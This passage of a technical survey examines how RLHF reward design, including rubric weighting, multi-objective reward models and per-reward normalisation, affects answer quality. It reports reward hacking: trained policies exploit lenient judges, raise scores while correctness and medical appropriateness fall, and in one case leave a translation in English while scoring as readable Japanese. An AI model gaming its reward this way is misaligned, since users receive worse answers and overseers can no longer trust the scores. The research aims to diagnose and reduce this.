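|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The balance of the rubrics is a plausible reason. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, had 90.2% of the weight. The policy met 27.6% of these before training and 42.5% afterwards. Criteria that forbid something or check whether a claim is true had 8.6% of the weight, and the share the policy met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

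The results fit the claim that training improves easy qualities first, but not the rest of the argument. The policy still failed more than half of the criteria for content, so this easy dimension had room for improvement. In every run, the training reward was also highest at or near the last checkpoint. The runs therefore show reward hacking without saturation, since correctness declined while the score still had plenty of room to rise.

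Judges make errors, and policies learn to exploit them. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three leading models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Often the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion or merely mentioned the right topic. A better judge reduced the exploitation but didn't end it. It also could not correct the balance of criteria in the rubric. The three leading models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when they didn't.

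### Changing only how the criteria combine

The closest thing to a direct test of collapse keeps the criteria fixed and changes how they are combined into one score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes such an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained to answer medical questions. A language model graded the answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of detailed criteria that an answer meets, using criteria similar to those in training. Appropriateness is based on criteria that doctors wrote and the training never used, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral.

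| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, with conditions that void a group | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Everything in one pass-or-fail verdict | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The weighted sum, which judged each criterion separately and combined the results only at the end, produced the least appropriate answers. A judge that read the whole list and returned one overall score did much better. If merging the criteria were the problem, one would expect the opposite. According to the paper, a sum lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another. A correct decision about urgent care can add no more to the total than a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to produce.

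The evidence for other explanations was weaker. Shortening answers by 42% left appropriateness at 27.1. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only by stopping the policy from learning, much as Gao and colleagues had found with ordinary reward models.

The researchers also measured how sensitive the reward was before any training by editing the original policy's answers to 300 medical cases. Under the weighted sum, naming an extra item raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, no more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase. The score was therefore already insensitive to a vital omission before training began. In a related set of runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. If the insensitivity mattered only after the policy had exhausted the easy criteria, the decline should have come later.

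The last row of the table does link collapse to a loss of spread. When a single verdict covered the whole list, all responses received the same reward in about two-thirds of the groups, probably because every response failed at least one criterion. The problem seems to be that the verdict has only two values. The overall score also merged everything into one number, but it could take intermediate values and reached higher coverage.

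These results are strongest for medicine. On scientific questions, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points. Combining the original criteria differently recovered at most 3.2 of those points, while rewriting the criteria in groups recovered 7.5. On writing tasks, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points even with the weighted sum, which the researchers could not explain. The weighted sum also raised the policy's average on seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6, and the rewritten groups raised it to 46.9.

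Other researchers change the criteria instead. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a fixed template earns rewards less reliably. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such revisions address only behaviour the policy has already shown, and proposes looking for exploits before training.

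### Separate ratings inside a learned reward model

A learned reward model can also produce separate scores. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a model, ArmoRM, to predict ratings on 19 dimensions, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They used ratings because comparisons discard information. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

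A small network, called a gating layer, then reads the prompt and chooses the weights:

score = sum of [weight for this prompt × (rating − λ × verbosity rating)]

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. They vary with the prompt, so safety can count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and for little in a mathematics problem. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues chose a value of λ for each dimension that removed its correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. That correction may not hold for a policy whose responses differ from those in the dataset.

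ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it took its features from. It did much better on difficult chat comparisons and reasoning, but slightly worse on ordinary chat. Some of the gain may come from the additional training data. The ArmoRM study did not train a policy with the model. When Razin and colleagues later used it as a gold reward, its scores for the policy's responses varied less than those of any of their five proxies, so a score built from 19 ratings doesn't necessarily vary widely.

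Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combined the two approaches. Their reward model, SMORM, computes one set of features and has two final layers. One gives a single preference score and the other gives a score for each attribute, such as correctness or coherence. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons + squared error on attribute ratings

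Ratings are scarcer than comparisons, and a model trained on ratings alone often ranks responses poorly. The layers share features, so the comparisons can improve the attribute scores and the ratings can improve the preference score.

The researchers tested SMORM on prompts from a different source than its training data. They used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy and a single-score gold model, with both PPO and best-of-n sampling up to n = 405. One earlier method raised the gold reward under PPO but lowered it under best-of-n. Another, which separated only length from quality, did the reverse. Combining the scores of two separately trained reward models, one for preferences and one for attributes, avoided the decline. But under best-of-n this combination did worse than an ordinary reward model, because the attribute model was weak. SMORM did best under both PPO and best-of-n.

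SMORM's preference score worked about as well alone as when the researchers averaged it with the attribute scores. With the preference score alone, the policy trained on a single number, as in ordinary RLHF, so the attribute ratings must have helped by giving the reward model better features. This is evidence that a reward model does harm when it can't distinguish certain qualities, and that better training can reduce the harm without keeping the scores separate.

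Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a high preference score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. The guarantee may be weak in practice, because the assumptions allow a minimum that hardly rises with the preference score. The average can also be high when one attribute scores badly.

### Limits and adjustable weights

Some methods keep the scores separate during policy training. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method from researchers at Peking University, replaces a fixed weight with a limit. Annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the developer trains a reward model for the first and a cost model for the second. The policy then tries to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a chosen level. In practice, training raises

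helpfulness reward − λ × cost

and adjusts λ along the way. If the average cost is over the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more in the next updates. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls. This automates the search for the right penalty, which a developer would otherwise find by trial and error. At any one moment, though, the policy is following a weighted sum. If the cost model can't tell a slightly harmful answer from a harmless one, no value of λ will help.

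Other methods train for many weightings at once. In LEMUR, Adikari and colleagues fit a separate reward model to each of several teachers with different priorities. They then train a set of policies, each with its own weights on the teachers' rewards, and adjust the weights to spread the policies across the trade-off frontier. Users choose the policy they like best. The policies learn from shared experience, which LEMUR rescores whenever the reward models change.

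In tests on a simulated lunar lander, two simulated walking or running robots and a robot arm closing a drawer, LEMUR outperformed the alternatives, including methods that pooled the teachers' feedback. Pooling can dilute an expert's judgment of, say, how securely a robot grips an object. Keeping a set of policies would take far more computing resources with large language models, which the experiments did not include.

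In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) describe MAESTRO, an approach for language models that takes less compute. It trains a single policy to follow weights given in its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Training has to cover many weightings, and the difficult ones vary with the task. Training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but failed for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore keeps shifting training towards the weightings on which the policy currently earns the least reward.

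MAESTRO achieved the best range of trade-offs on most of the tasks tested, using 8.95 hours of GPU time, about a tenth of what it took to train a separate policy for each weighting. But the reward for each response is still a weighted sum of rewards. Letting users choose the weights helps when they want different things, but it doesn't improve a helpfulness score that no longer distinguishes good answers from better ones.

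### How collapse returns at the update

Separate scores can also lose information when the training algorithm combines them. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so two responses with summed rewards of 0 and 1 get the same advantages as two with 0 and 2. To avoid this, *GDPO* proposes normalising each reward separately, adding the results, and then normalising again over the whole batch. The table compares the methods for two responses and two pass-or-fail tests, leaving out the final batch normalisation.

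| Tests passed by each response | GRPO | GRPO without the division | Each reward normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None and one | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| None and both | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| One each, but different tests | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Removing the division is enough to distinguish the first two rows. But in an experiment on using software tools, a policy trained without the division improved at choosing the right tool and never reliably learned the required format. Normalising each score separately improved both. In mathematics training, correctness began to fall after about 400 steps of GRPO but kept rising with *GDPO*'s method, which also improved accuracy on a competition benchmark by up to 6.3%.

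In the last row, each of three responses passes one test, two of them the first test and one the second. With equal weights, the separately normalised rewards cancel exactly and every advantage is zero, although *GDPO* suggests that there would still be a signal. This isn't a flaw, because a developer who values the tests equally has no reason to prefer any of the three. Separate normalisation can give a signal here only if the weights are unequal.

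Separate normalisation also prevents one reward from dominating because of its scale. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had proposed a similar method for this reason. They proved that, for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage is

standard deviation of that reward / standard deviation of the total

If two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 are added together, their correlations with the sum are 0.20 and 0.98, so a policy trained on the sum mostly optimises the second. If each reward is normalised separately before they are added, both correlations are 0.71.

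In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy learned to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. One output was still in English but scored 0.99 for readable Japanese. GPT-4o-mini preferred the GRPO-trained policy's translations to the original policy's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for a policy trained with each reward normalised separately.

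But separate normalisation can make saturation worse. Suppose response A scores 0.60 for correctness and 0.98 for format, while B scores 0.50 and 1.00. The sums are 1.58 and 1.50, so ordinary GRPO favours A. Normalising each score separately makes A's 0.10 lead in correctness count as much as B's 0.02 lead in format, so both responses get an advantage of zero. A dimension on which responses hardly differ any more has less influence on a plain sum, and separate normalisation restores that influence.

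Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, address this by tracking how close each reward is to its maximum. Their method, SA-MRPO, calculates

saturation = (average reward in the batch − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

and multiplies each reward's weight by (1 − saturation)^γ, where γ sets the strength of the adjustment. If the example were the whole batch and γ were 1, correctness would get a weight of 0.45 and format 0.01. Response A would then have the advantage again.

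SA-MRPO beat *GDPO*'s method on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, although each result came from one training run. The measure works best for rewards with a known maximum that the policy can reach. Bradley–Terry scores have no maximum and an arbitrary zero, so a developer using a learned reward model would need another way to detect that a dimension has stopped being useful. A reward can also stop distinguishing responses correctly while its average is still far from its maximum.

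### One direction for each update

All these methods end in one change to the policy's parameters. If honesty favours raising a parameter and helpfulness favours lowering it, a single update can't do both, so each method needs a way to set how much each objective counts. A critic could therefore say that separate scores only postpone the collapse. Safe RLHF combines the scores with λ, MAESTRO with weights in the prompt, and *GDPO* by adding normalised rewards.

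Postponing the collapse is still useful because it makes the trade-off visible. In an ordinary reward model, the weights depend on which comparisons the developer collected, and changing them means training the model again. With separate scores, the developer can change a weight directly. However, *GDPO* reports that when one objective is much easier than another, the policy often optimizes the easy one whatever the weights. Counting the easy reward only when the response scored above a threshold on the hard one worked better. A combined score can include such a rule, but the developer needs the separate scores to write it.

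Separate scores can also help a developer find where a reward model has lost accuracy. Suppose its overall accuracy on the current policy's responses falls from 70% to 62%. The developer can't tell from that figure alone what to fix. But if accuracy is steady at 74% for helpfulness and has dropped from 66% to 51% for correctness, the developer knows to collect new comparisons from people who can check facts, and to give the correctness score less influence in the meantime.

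This check requires fresh human judgments on each dimension. Distinguishing 55% accuracy from guessing takes about 400 pairs, so six dimensions would need about 2,400 judgments at every checkpoint. SA-MRPO avoids this work by tracking only average rewards, and Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to compare qualities before and after training. Neither study measured how well separate scores matched human rankings of the policy's own responses as training went on. That measurement would show whether accuracy falls mainly on underweighted dimensions, as expected if collapse causes saturation, or on all dimensions together as the responses become more alike.
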